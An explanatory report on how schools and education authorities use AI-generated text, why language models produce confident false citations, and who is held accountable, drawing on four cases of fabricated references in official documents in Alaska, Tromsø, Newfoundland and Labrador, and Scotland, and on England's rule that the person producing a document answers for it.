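# Human checking of AI-generated outputs in school planning, reporting and decisions, and who is accountable for errors

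## How AI output enters school documents and decisions, and what it means to check it

Human checking of AI output in school administration means comparing what an AI system has produced with evidence from another source before a school relies on it. AI output here means any text, figure, score, flag or prediction that an AI system produces and a school, district, council or education ministry uses. Staff in these bodies now use AI to draft policies, strategic plans and school closure proposals, to write reports to parents and plans for pupils with disabilities, to summarise minutes, to prepare risk assessments and budgets, and to score tests. Some of the output is false. When nobody notices an error, it goes to a board, a parent or a court under the name of someone who may not have known that AI wrote it, and people then disagree about who should have caught it and who should be held accountable.

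### What schools use AI for

The Chiltern Learning Trust, which runs a group of schools in England, developed guidance on AI with the Chartered College of Teaching and the Department for Education. Schools Week reports that the updated guidance covers many administrative uses, including comparing a school's policies with new statutory rules, writing risk assessments for trips, drafting next year's budget from the last three, and pulling decisions out of meeting minutes. Staff may also use AI for first drafts of support plans for pupils with special needs. The developers are stricter about education, health and care plans (EHCPs), the legally binding plans for such pupils, and say staff should not leave contributions to an EHCP to AI without a significant professional review.

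School principals in the United States now commonly use generative AI. In *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 principals between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 84% used it for at least one of four tasks: administrative busywork (72%), preparing meetings and presentations (71%), data analysis and reporting, and designing staff training. In an earlier RAND survey, reported by K-12 Dive, 58% of principals used AI for work in 2023–24. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between the figures is only a rough guide to growth.

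Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports answers that the polling service Teacher Tapp collected from roughly 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in England in November and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for schoolwork, 41% used it for letters to parents and 39% for school reports, rising to 55% for reports in primary schools. A YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers, described in Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, also gives 39% for pupil reports. The two polls differ widely on marking, with 46% of AI users in Teacher Tapp's figures and 8% in YouGov's. Perhaps teachers counted some help with feedback as marking in one poll and not in the other. Whatever the reason, quoting either marking figure alone would be misleading.

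School documents carry the most legal weight in special education. An individualized education program (IEP) is the plan that US law requires for a pupil with a disability. *Hand in Hand*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), found that 57% of 275 special-education teachers had used AI in 2024–25 to help with IEPs or related accommodation plans, known as 504 plans. The figure was 39% the year before, though the question was worded differently. Fifteen per cent had used AI to write a plan in full, but this figure does not show how carefully the teachers read the plan afterwards.

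*How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes a tool in Mesquite, Texas, that gathers a pupil's data from several district systems and identifies trends. Teachers there reported that the time needed to prepare an IEP fell from as much as three hours to about 45 minutes. The district's head of special education says the tool flags missing information for the teacher instead of making something up. Many teachers don't have a tool with this safeguard. Education Week (2025) found that practice ranges from districts that vet and buy a platform to teachers who use consumer chatbots on their own.

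Rules and training have come more slowly, and surveys differ on how common rules are. Campos and Singleton found that 58% of principals had no written policy on generative AI. In CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of 607 district technology leaders by the Consortium for School Networking, 79% said their district had AI guidelines. Both can be true, since a district may have guidelines when a school has no policy of its own, and a guideline may be looser than a policy. But a district guideline will not lead a principal who has never heard of it to have AI output checked. When Laird and colleagues asked teachers what their AI training had covered, only 17% said it included how to monitor and check an AI system.

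### Text and scores need different checks

A strict human check requires a person to compare an AI output with evidence outside that output and to have the power to change or reject it. Reading a draft for tone doesn't qualify. Neither does asking the chatbot whether its sources are real, because the answer is more output from the same system.

Generated text is easier to check because the evidence already exists, and looking at it usually takes far less time than writing the document did. If a draft plan gives a school's enrolment as 412, someone can open the enrolment register. If the minutes record that the governors approved a contract, someone can listen to the recording of the meeting.

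Scores, flags and predictions are harder to check. Suppose software gives a pupil's essay three marks out of six. A teacher can confirm that the software scored the right pupil's essay and added the marks correctly, but to find out whether three is the right mark, she has to read and mark the essay herself, which is the work the software was meant to save. A district can estimate how often the software is wrong by having people re-mark one essay in twenty. This is useful, but it doesn't help a pupil whose essay was marked wrongly and not re-marked.

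In CoSN's survey, 38% of districts used AI tools to monitor pupils' safety. These tools typically scan what pupils write and alert an adult, who can check the flagged messages, but nobody reads the ones the software missed. Predictions are hard to check for a different reason. When software gives a pupil a 70% chance of dropping out, there is not yet any outcome to compare that with. If a counsellor steps in and the pupil stays, the prediction may have been wrong or the help may have worked.

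Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center, whom Peetz Stephens interviewed about the Mesquite tool, worries that an AI system may rely on a single piece of data, draw a false conclusion about a child and not disclose it. If a teacher never sees the conclusion behind a score or suggestion, she can't check it against the child's record. This matters most in high-stakes decisions, those that change a pupil's or teacher's position: placement, promotion, discipline, a grade that counts, a contract.

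### Why false statements read so well

Systems like ChatGPT run on language models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of writing to predict which fragment of text is likely to come next, then adjust it towards answers that people rate as good. The model writes by repeating that prediction, and the basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts. Most of the time the likely continuation is true, because the training text contains many true statements. But it can also be false and still be just as grammatical and sound just as confident.

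The problem is clearest in references. An academic citation has a fixed form of surnames, year, title and journal, and a model can fill it in convincingly whether or not the article exists. A citation of a study, book or report that does not exist is called a fabricated reference. Tools that search the web before answering are more likely to cite real sources, but they can still misreport what those sources say. Education Week lists both invented studies and misreported findings from real ones among the hazards for teachers who write IEPs with AI.

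Each kind of error requires a different comparison. A fabricated reference is the quickest to find, since searching a library catalogue for the title usually takes only a minute or two. A wrong figure takes longer, because the checker has to know which record holds the right one. If the AI has misreported a real source, the checker has to read the source to catch the error, and she may not do so if finding that the source exists has already reassured her.

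Omissions are harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to look up. If a meeting summary leaves out a parent's objection, only someone who attended or checks the recording will notice. Another child's details can also turn up in a report or plan, perhaps because a teacher reused an old draft or prompt. A teacher who knows the pupil may see this at once, but a manager who has never met the child probably won't. The mistake misdescribes the pupil and exposes the other child's private information.

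### One false sentence, from draft to correction

In an invented example, a district is considering whether to merge two primary schools, and a planning officer asks a chatbot for a paragraph on how mergers affect pupils. The paragraph includes this sentence: "A 2018 study of 212 merged primary schools found that reading scores recovered within a year." The chatbot gives a full reference for the study, but the study does not exist.

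The officer is in the best position to catch the error because she knows which paragraph came from the chatbot, and nobody after her will know unless she marks it. Searching for the title would be enough. But it is late, the paragraph reads like a consultant's work, and the plan still has to go to the district's education adviser, who knows the research.

Expert review could also catch the sentence if the adviser thought a one-year recovery surprisingly quick and asked to see the article. But he receives a formatted 60-page document with a bibliography, which normally means that somebody has read the sources listed. So he spends his afternoon checking whether the plan's argument holds together, and the false study helps it do so.

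The next step is sign-off, the recorded act by which a named person approves a document or decision for use. No director will open every source in a 60-page plan, but she could ask for a list of who opened them and refuse to sign until she gets it. Instead, she signs once she sees that the adviser has reviewed the plan.

Once the plan is published, the sentence reaches people who have reason to doubt it. A parent at the smaller school looks for the study, can't find it and writes to the board. A check before sign-off would have taken minutes, but correcting the plan now involves much more than deleting the sentence. Someone has to work out whether the board relied on it when it voted, whether the transport budget assumed the merger, and what to say to families who have already moved their children.

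Three people handled the plan before publication. Suppose, for illustration, that each would find the false study seven times in ten if they checked. If all three check independently, the sentence about it stays in the plan 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the time, or less than 3%. If only the officer checks, because the adviser and the director trust the officer to have done it, the sentence stays in 30% of the time. If the officer was also trusting the adviser, nobody checks, and the sentence is always published with three people's approval. Adding a fourth reader who also assumes someone else has checked would not make the error any more likely to be found.

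In the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø, a report behind a plan to close schools cited studies that do not exist. A person who checks AI output may still miss errors like this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments.

### Who has to answer

Being accountable for an error means having to explain it, correct it and bear consequences for it. Liability is narrower, and means a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. The director in the example may be accountable to her board for the false study without being liable to any parent. An accountability gap exists when an error does harm and either no person or body can be held to account for it, or the one held to account could not have prevented it.

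The idea that nobody might be accountable goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the premise that we can justly hold a person responsible only for what she controls, and that control requires her to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, so the operator who runs it within that specification is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

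Matthias argues that learning machines upset this division of responsibility because their behaviour depends partly on experience gained after they leave the factory. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. In such cases, Matthias writes, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

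The obvious reply is to have a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. Matthias answers this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He says that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That seems right for his example but mostly wrong for a school plan, because looking up a citation is much quicker than writing the plan, so the district can use the chatbot and still check its output. The planning officer also had some control in Matthias's sense, since she could find out which sentence was false before she passed it on, even though she couldn't predict it. His argument applies much more strongly to automated marking, where checking every score means marking every essay again.

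Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided his gap into four, covering culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is roughly the duty to prevent harm. The division is useful for schools because a district may have nobody it could fairly punish for an error and still owe the public an explanation.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases where the wrong person takes the blame for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

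Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another, misleading reading and shut off pumps they should have left running. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor going. With the blame on the operators, the equipment seems sound and, in Elish's words, "the human operator becomes the faulty feature of the system".

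Elish does not think this always happens. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to software, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. She thinks crumple zones are more likely in the first days after a well-publicised failure. She also states that she is writing about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability.

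Elish's description only partly fits the planning officer. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading reading in front of them, while the officer had a library catalogue. If she had time to use it, blaming her is not obviously misplaced. If her managers gave her the chatbot, two days and no training in how to check its output, Elish's description fits much better. A teacher who acts on a risk score without being able to see what produced it is even closer to the position of those operators.

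There are four views on who should check AI output and who should answer for errors. The first is that the person who signs a document answers for everything in it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The second is that the institution must organise the checking, give staff the time and means to do it, and take responsibility for the result. The third is that AI should not be used for certain documents and decisions, because checking afterwards cannot make up for the missing human judgement. The fourth is that governments and suppliers, the companies that build or sell the tools, should take on more of the burden, because a single school can neither test an AI system properly nor change how it works.

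## Four official education documents with false sources, and who answered for them

Between 2024 and 2026, education authorities in Alaska, Norway, Canada and Scotland published official documents citing works that apparently do not exist. In all four cases, reporters found out roughly who produced the documents and what officials said once the errors were public.

The evidence that AI was involved varies in strength across the four cases. In Alaska, the education commissioner admitted that AI had produced the false references. The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø admitted using AI as an aid. In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, a minister denied that anyone had used AI, but the next government stated that AI had generated the false references. Education Scotland, the national agency in charge of the curriculum, admits that it used AI for editing but not that AI caused the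 errors. A reference to a book that nobody wrote is strong evidence of AI use but not proof, because people also leave dummy references in drafts and garble real ones.

### Alaska: a search for extra sources

In October 2024, Alaska's state board of education considered a resolution directing the state education department to write a model policy on restricting cellphones in schools. The Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024), a reprint of Claire Stremple's story for the Alaska Beacon, describes how officials drafted the resolution. Bryan Zadalis, the department's spokesperson, wrote a draft, and the commissioner, Deena Bishop, then put it into a generative AI tool to look for more sources. The department posted the resolution on its website before the board's meeting without disclosing that AI had been used.

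Four of the six citations were false. They named real journals, and their links worked but led to articles on other subjects. The citation for a supposed study showing that phone bans improve pupils' performance linked to an article about sexualised behaviour on Facebook. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, reviewed the list for Stremple and said the pattern was typical of a language model. A reader with no expertise in education or AI would have seen that something was wrong by clicking on the links, and there were only six references to check.

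The officials' explanation changed as Stremple kept asking. When she asked whether the department had used AI, Zadalis replied that many of the sources had been "placeholders" while staff reviewed the final ones. Bishop later said she had used AI to create the citations and the department had posted a first draft by mistake. She said she had noticed her error before the meeting and sent board members the correct citations. The board adopted the resolution.

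The version that Bishop said the board had voted on still had errors when Stremple read it. If Bishop's account is right, internal checking worked, but late, and only the public saw the uncorrected draft. One sentence in the draft claimed that pupils in schools with phone restrictions had lower stress and higher academic achievement, and credited this to a 2019 study that does not exist. The corrected text still referred to that study, and the new citation beside it led to a real paper about mental health that did not examine academic results. According to the Juneau Empire, that paper also did not find a direct correlation between phone use and depression or loneliness.

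When the sources turned out to be false, the department had simply put others in the same places.

 

Stremple found a real study by Melissa DiMartino of New York Tech, which showed that smartphones affect course comprehension and well-being among college students. DiMartino has not studied adolescents but expects the effects to be larger for them. A more careful correction would have changed the resolution's sentence to fit this evidence. Instead, the department replaced a fabricated reference with a misreported real one, which is harder to catch.

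Bishop answered for the error to the extent that she publicly said she was the one who had used the AI. She also said there was "nothing nefarious" about the mistakes and that they had caused no discernible harm. She is probably right about direct harm, since the resolution only asked for a model policy. But the board still voted on a false account of the research, and the Juneau Empire mentions no penalty for anyone. Pavlick was reluctant to blame the users at all. She thought that people mistake chatbots for search engines and that AI researchers should have taught them better. Her explanation excuses the first mistake more easily than the second, because the department knew the AI had invented sources by the time it corrected the document.

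### Tromsø: eight schools and 18 sources

In February 2025 the municipality of Tromsø, in the far north of Norway, presented a plan to restructure its schools and kindergartens that would close eight schools. The project manager, Arne Christian Vangdal, acknowledged that some journeys would get longer. A working group had prepared the proposal, including a review of research meant to show how such changes affect children, and the municipality had sent it out for public consultation.

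Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025), from a Norwegian education magazine, reports that the local newspaper iTromsø could trace only seven of the 18 entries in the source list. An untraced source may still exist, but the supposed authors confirmed that at least two of these did not. Thomas Nordahl, a professor at the University of Inland Norway, had not written the 2018 book on quality in schools that the working group attributed to him. Peder Haug, a professor of education, had not written a 2024 book on inclusion and quality, though he had published one called *Inclusion* ten years earlier.

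Haug also said that if anyone wanted to use his book in a debate about closing or centralising schools, it would almost have to be as an argument against doing so. The false reference therefore made a real authority appear to support a plan that, as he saw it, his actual work weighed against. A checker who corrected only the title and year would not have fixed this.

Accounts differ on who noticed first. Utdanningsnytt credits the newspaper, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1009*, an entry in a public register of AI failures, credits residents. Either way, the discovery came from outside the administration. Tina Gjøvik, who chaired the parents' council at one of the local schools, said that parents had long been trying to understand the report's factual basis, and that their difficulty made sense if that basis was false.

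Stig Tore Johnsen, the municipality's chief executive, said that people had written the research review but had used AI as an aid. After a day of going through the document, the administration had found many of the same errors itself, which shows that staff could find them once they looked. Searching for the titles of all 18 entries would have taken well under an hour.

Johnsen said the municipality deeply regretted the errors and stopped the consultation for six months. The AI Incident Database notes that he publicly accepted responsibility, although nothing indicates that he personally used the AI. Unlike Bishop, who answered for her own actions, he answered for what people under him had done. He also had the power to stop the process, which the officer who typed the prompt presumably lacked.

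The consultation was stopped, but Vangdal said the project team was still trying to find out what had gone wrong. Markus Akselbo, a Conservative politician, promised a full review of how the municipality uses sources. Barbara Vögele of the Green Party made a more serious accusation. It seemed to her that somebody had started from the conclusion and then asked for material to support it. If she was right, checking the references would correct the bibliography but not the reasoning, since a determined official can usually find 11 real publications to support almost any conclusion. The use of Haug's name fits her suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a language model asked for Norwegian research on school quality might well have produced his name without anyone wanting a particular answer.

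The municipality maintained that it still needed a new school structure, and it may have been right. A false source removes one reason to believe a plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. Jonas Stein, a researcher at the University of Tromsø, thought the affair would make the question very hard to resolve, because people who had lost confidence in the first report would have little reason to trust the next.

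### Newfoundland and Labrador: nobody knows where the errors came in

The Education Accord was a much larger project. The provincial government announced it in January 2024 and appointed two education professors at Memorial University, Karen Goodnough and Anne Burke, to lead it. They spent 18 months on it, with advice from education experts and others. The resulting 418-page, ten-year plan covers early childhood to adult learning and makes 110 recommendations. It cost more than $755,000, and the Liberal government released it in August 2025.

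On 12 September the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the document's citations were to works that do not exist. Price (2025), in *Canada*, reproduces extracts from that story. Sarah Martin, a political scientist at Memorial University, had spent days on the document and found several fabricated citations herself. She told CBC she could imagine no explanation other than fabrication for the references she couldn't find.

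The accord had more than 400 references, so the known false ones made up less than 4%, compared with four of six in Alaska. A low rate makes errors harder to notice, because a reader who checks five references at random will most likely find that all five exist. Checking 400 references at two minutes each would take a little over 13 hours, or only about two working days at the end of an 18-month project. That check would show whether the works exist, but not whether they support the accord's claims.

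The accord cited a 2008 National Film Board of Canada film called *Schoolyard Games*, but the board confirmed that no such film exists. Price reports that exactly the same citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide, which warns on its first page that many of its examples are fictitious. A language model could have learned the example from the guide and presented it as real, or a person could have copied it as a template and forgotten to replace it. The citation clearly shows that nobody checked the reference, but it is much weaker evidence that AI wrote it.

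The education minister, Bernard Davis, was sure that AI was not involved. The radio station VOCM reported that he told reporters that Friday it was "preposterous" to think that someone would ask a machine for a whole accord with 450 citations. He did not address the more likely possibility that someone wrote the accord by hand and used a chatbot to tidy the bibliography or fill in missing sources, much as Bishop had done in Alaska. Davis also said that he did not yet know how the errors had occurred, so it is difficult to see how he could rule out AI.

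His distinction between the references and the recommendations was more defensible, at least in principle. He insisted that the false citations had not affected any of the recommendations. Paul Dinn, then in opposition, asked how anyone knew, and whether officials were simply removing the citations or also reviewing the passages that relied on them. James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial University, went through the report himself. In an article republished by FIPA, a freedom-of-information group in British Columbia, he said that some of the accord's key statements relied on a single reference, which was fake.

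A fairly simple test for this dispute is to find the sentence that depends on each false citation, look for other evidence for it, and ask whether a recommendation would change without the sentence. Davis expected the errors to be fixed by the end of the day, which would have left time to delete 15 references but hardly any to check the sentences that relied on them. In the end, the government took the accord off its website.

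Goodnough and Burke told CBC on 15 September that they did not know where the mistakes had been made and could "only assume that it happened with the government". Josh Lepawsky, who had resigned from the advisory board in January, had already complained of a flawed process that led to top-down recommendations. His complaint supports the idea that others shaped the text, but it was not about the references.

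The government changed after an election campaign in which the Progressive Conservative leader, Tony Wakeham, had promised to investigate the report thoroughly and publish the full original instead of a version edited by the government. Dinn, who had asked in September what exactly was being corrected, became education minister and took on responsibility for the corrections. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* quotes a statement from his department that called the citations "generated by AI" unacceptable and promised strict review and human verification of any use of AI within government.

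The Independent reasonably takes this as a hint that the government itself was to blame, but the department named no person, office or tool. The new ministers were also describing events under their opponents, so admitting a fault in government was easier for them than it would have been for Davis. Comparing the manuscript that Goodnough and Burke submitted with the file that the government published would give better evidence. If the false references appear only in the published file, the professors were right, but if they are also in the manuscript, the government did not add them. Anyone could make this comparison if Wakeham releases the original as promised.

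The government hired Brack and Brine, a research and editing firm in Labrador, to review every reference. The date for the corrected accord slipped from the end of that Friday to "the coming weeks" in October, and then to the new year. Meanwhile, supporters of the accord had to defend a document that nobody could read on the official website. Paul Walsh of the province's autism society hoped the affair would not detract from what he considered a solid core message. LeBlanc thought the stain would remain even after the references were fixed.

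The province already had a policy on responsible AI use when the accord came out, and Wakeham's office at first told reporters that it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies. The government committed to one only after The Independent found at least four non-existent citations in a second official report, a $1.6 million health workforce plan by the consulting firm Deloitte. This is close to a full accountability gap. The government took on the work of correcting the accord, but the people named on it said the errors were not theirs, and by then nobody had shown who put the false sources in.

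### Education Scotland: an admission about editing

Scotland is partway through revising what its schools teach. Education Scotland's *The Curriculum Improvement Cycle* describes a ten-year review process, with a new curriculum framework for schools to adopt from August 2028. Early in this work, the agency issued evidence papers on the subjects under review to inform the new curriculum. Its publication list, *Progress and Publications*, names only Education Scotland as the author of the paper on numeracy and mathematics.

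Other organisations used such papers in their own arguments. In *Expressive Arts Curriculum Background and Evidence Paper provides evidence and advocacy*, NSEAD, a society for art and design teachers, recommended the arts paper of March 2026 as a comprehensive round-up of research. This shows why false references in such papers could spread, though it is not evidence that the arts paper contained any.

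Brodie Runciman, who trains teachers at the University of Edinburgh, went through the papers and found about 20 references that he could not match to any real book, article or report. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error* gives the fullest account of his findings, but HeadTopics condenses newspaper stories and makes mistakes of its own. The article says a reference to *Drama for Change*, dated 2025, is impossible because that year has not arrived yet. Runciman raised his concerns in April 2026, and the actual problem with the reference was that he could find no such work.

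Runciman also found factual errors. One paper claimed that more than 200,000 pupils had studied physical education at Higher level, the main school-leaving qualification. Fewer than 150,000 pupils in total had sat exams in any subject at that level or the levels directly above and below it. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis* also describes a paper that put the Last Supper on a Friday, and language lessons that contained mangled French and Spanish phrases. Searching a library catalogue would not have caught any of these errors. Anyone who knew roughly how many teenagers there are in Scotland would have noticed the physical education error, which suggests that nobody with that knowledge read the sentence attentively.

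After Runciman's warning in April, the government passed the matter to Education Scotland, which corrected the papers and added a note that it had used AI to edit the text. According to one HeadTopics summary, the agency insisted that the AI was not responsible for the inaccuracies. *Education Scotland Faces Backlash Over AI Curriculum And Error-Plagued Papers*, also from HeadTopics, reports that the agency did not disclose whether AI was the main cause. The agency may have said different things at different times, or one of the summaries may be wrong. In neither account did the agency admit that AI invented the references.

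Runciman doubts that the AI only edited the papers, because the false sources were part of their core evidence. He may be right, but even if the agency's account is accurate, the AI could still have introduced the errors, since a language model can change or add references while editing the sentences around them. If AI played no part in the errors, then staff cited about 20 works that Runciman could not trace, and that would also need explaining. Comparing the drafts from before and after the AI editing would probably settle the question.

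The errors became a political matter only in November, seven months after the warning. Meghan Gallacher, the Scottish Conservatives' education spokesperson, asked why officials had dismissed the concerns and accused ministers of shifting responsibility to the agency. A government spokesperson replied that Education Scotland had learned of the errors earlier in the year and had corrected them. The agency said it had acted promptly. That seems a fair defence of the corrections, but a weaker one of how the agency handled readers who had already used the papers, since correcting a file online doesn't help someone who saved the old version unless the agency also tells them what has changed. None of the replies named a person who had approved the papers.

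The Scottish Government had published guidance on AI for schools in March, with input from Education Scotland (Scottish Government, *AI guidance for schools*). By November, according to HeadTopics, the agency was also proposing that pupils learn to compare AI answers with independent sources, which is much the same check that its own papers had needed.

On 27 November the Scottish executive of NASUWT, a teachers' union, took up the matter. HeadTopics' *NASUWT Demands Halt to SNP Curriculum Reform Following AI Errors* quotes a motion calling for a change to the timetable and an investigation into why the agency had sidelined teachers' views in favour of AI. These demands are milder than the halt in the article's title. Union officials said AI mistakes had damaged teachers' trust in the reform.

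The union complained about the draft curriculum that Education Scotland published on 4 November, as well as the evidence papers. One teacher called the draft an "AI smash job", but AI use there is only suspected. Teachers found the drafts vague and confusing, which doesn't show that AI wrote them, because committees produced curriculum documents like that before chatbots existed. Newspapers also reported a passage about pornography addiction in a health draft alongside the AI errors. The passage was later removed, but nothing connects it to AI. The complaint that the agency gave teachers too little time to comment doesn't depend on whether AI was used.

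The education secretary, Màiri McAllan, also asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that had reviewed the Scottish curriculum in 2021, for a short review of the reform. In the Scottish Government's *OECD to advise on curriculum implementation*, she gives two reasons, the scale of the reform and the need for independent assurance. The announcement does not mention AI or the false references, so there is no good reason to present the review as a consequence of them. The OECD will examine whether the framework follows its earlier recommendations, how ready schools are, and how the agency developed the materials, which could in principle include the use of AI. It is due to report in time for the government to finalise the framework before August 2027.

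### Outsiders found the errors, and why that may mislead

In Tromsø, Newfoundland and Scotland, people outside the responsible body found false references that had passed through every internal step before publication. In Alaska, Bishop says she caught her own mistake, but a reporter then found errors her correction had missed.

These cases can't show how often internal checking works, because newspapers don't hear about the false references that officials delete before publication. A set of public scandals will therefore contain almost only failures, however many errors officials catch. The cases do show that a commissioner, a municipal administration, a provincial government and a national agency all put their authority behind documents whose references somebody could have disproved with a search engine.

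Only some of the people who found the errors were experts. Nordahl and Haug knew what they had written, and Runciman knew the field, but Stremple mostly needed to follow links. The outsiders all had a reason to check and no reason to assume that a colleague already had. Each document was also public and listed its sources. Very little of what schools write with AI has such readers. The child's parent may be the only person outside the school who reads an IEP, and it has no bibliography for a journalist to check. If an error in the plan gets past the teacher, an outsider is probably much less likely to find it than in these four cases.

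| Document | Disclosure of AI use | Who answered for it | Who found the errors | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, cellphone resolution (2024) | None in the document; the commissioner admitted it after a reporter's questions | Commissioner Deena Bishop, who had used the AI herself | Bishop, by her own account; a reporter found more in the corrected version | The board adopted the resolution; the department changed the references, but errors remained |
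| Tromsø, school closure plan (2025) | The municipality admitted using AI as an aid after the errors came out | Chief executive Stig Tore Johnsen, for the administration | The newspaper iTromsø or residents; accounts differ | The municipality stopped the consultation for six months |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, Education Accord (2025) | One minister denied AI use; the next government called the citations AI-generated | No named person; the co-chairs pointed to the government | CBC and academics | The government withdrew the accord and hired a firm to check every reference |
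| Education Scotland, evidence papers (2026) | The agency added a note about AI editing after the warning | The agency, with no named person | A university lecturer | The agency corrected the papers; a union asked for an investigation and a later timetable |

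## The view that the person who signs the document answers for it

No named person answered for the false references in Newfoundland's Education Accord or in Education Scotland's evidence papers. The oldest and simplest remedy is to have someone sign each document and answer for every statement in it, whether the statement came from a colleague, a consultant or a chatbot.

### The case for the rule

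School staff already answer for text they didn't write. A head teacher who signs a reference that her deputy drafted can't disown it later. Long before ChatGPT, teachers picked report comments from banks of stock phrases and had to explain any that didn't fit the child. On this view, AI is another source of draft text, and using it doesn't change what the signer owes the reader. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, the Scottish Government similarly treats the teaching profession's existing values, including integrity and the use of professional judgement, as relevant to AI.

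The signer also tends to have information that the AI doesn't have. A class teacher has watched a pupil for months, and a head knows which school building leaks. This knowledge makes checking possible. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence in education* (2023), the first official statement on the subject for schools in England, notes that people can sense-check AI output only if they already have something in mind to compare it with.

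A rule that applies whatever tool was used also removes the need to prove that AI was involved. If one person had signed Newfoundland's accord, that person would have owed the public an explanation whether or not AI had produced the citations. The rule avoids much of Matthias's problem with learning machines too, because the signer controls what goes out under her name.

Finally, the rule gives one person a reason to check. In the invented merger plan, the director would have been more likely to ask who had opened the sources if she had expected to explain any false sentence to the board herself.

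### The English rule and its two parties

The Department for Education adopted this view in March 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. It stated that, whatever tools staff use, the quality and content of the final document remain the professional responsibility of "the person who produces it and the organisation they belong to". The statement originally covered "administrative plans, policies or documents", but the department's October revision, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), dropped the word "administrative". Before then, a school might have argued that a pupil's report was a professional judgement and fell outside the rule, but that argument would have been hard to make after the revision.

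The October revision also relaxed the rule on personal data, which matters for pupil reports. In March the department had told staff never to enter personal data into generative AI tools. From October a school could do so where strictly necessary, provided that the product and the school's procedures complied with data protection law. A teacher who followed the March version could ask only for a generic comment and add the child's details herself. Under the October version a school could, in some circumstances, let a chatbot use the child's own record. The AI could therefore supply much more of the content, but responsibility for the result did not change.

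The version now in force dates from 12 August 2025. The Department for Education revised the paper three times that year, and its notes on the changes concern intellectual property, a link to training materials, and how the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, looks at AI. None mentions responsibility, though the notes are too brief to list every change of wording. The department's restatement of the rule in June 2025 is better evidence that it survived. *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), a post on the department's Education Hub blog, told teachers that final responsibility "always rests with them and their school or college". *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, a guide from Third Space Learning, a company that sells an AI maths tutor, reports no substantive rewrite since August 2025. In May 2026 the department updated its training module, *Interacting with generative AI in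 education* (2025), which still says staff should always follow the policy paper.

The rule has also remained in place while the products given as examples have changed. In 2023 the Department for Education named ChatGPT and Google Bard. Google has since renamed Bard, and the department now names ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

The rule has less legal force than "always follow" suggests. Freeths' *DfE's updated AI and education policy*, a law firm's commentary on the June 2025 version, explains that the DfE paper does not have guidance status and that schools remain free to choose how they use AI. The rule presumably applies to teachers mostly through their employers, who can write it into school policy and discipline them for ignoring it.

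The department names both the teacher and the school as responsible, without dividing the responsibility between them. This helps parents, who can complain to either without working out which was at fault, but it is much less useful for settling disputes between the teacher and the school. If a report goes out with a false statement, the school can argue, consistently with the rule, that the teacher should have checked it. The teacher can argue, just as consistently, that the school provided the chatbot and gave her only a weekend to write 150 reports.

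A rule could divide responsibility, making the teacher answer for whether the comment is true of the child and the school for whether she had a suitable tool and enough time. Parts of the 2025 paper lean towards this. Forbes Solicitors' *Key takeaways on Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in Education* (2025) lists steps schools should take under that paper, such as carrying out risk assessments and finding out whether staff use AI in ways the school hasn't approved. But the list doesn't settle who answers for a particular false sentence if the school did its risk assessment and the teacher still missed the error.

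The English rule also differs slightly from this view, because it applies to the person who "produced" the document. That is usually the person who signs a pupil's report, but for the merger plan it would be the planning officer, even though the director signs it. A school that wants the signer to answer for everything has to make that rule itself.

### Pupil reports in New South Wales and Queensland

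The Australian states of New South Wales and Queensland apply the same principle to the chatbots their education departments provide. Teachers may use them to help word reports to parents, but remain responsible for what the reports say. Victoria, by contrast, bans AI-written reports.

The New South Wales Department of Education tried out its chatbot, NSWEduChat, in 16 schools in early 2024 and opened it to all staff later that year. The department's page *NSWEduChat*, last modified in June 2026, tells staff that they "always have the responsibility to check the accuracy" of anything the chatbot produces. The page doesn't mention pupil reports, so this general rule has to cover them. Kowal's *AI Is in Every NSW Public School Classroom* (2025) described teachers using the chatbot to plan lessons, mark assignments and write reports. A deputy secretary of the department told Kowal that teachers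 and principals reported saving 90 minutes a week. The chatbot is better suited to reports than a public one, because the department's *Unlock the game-changing capabilities of NSWEduChat* describes it as safe for personal information.

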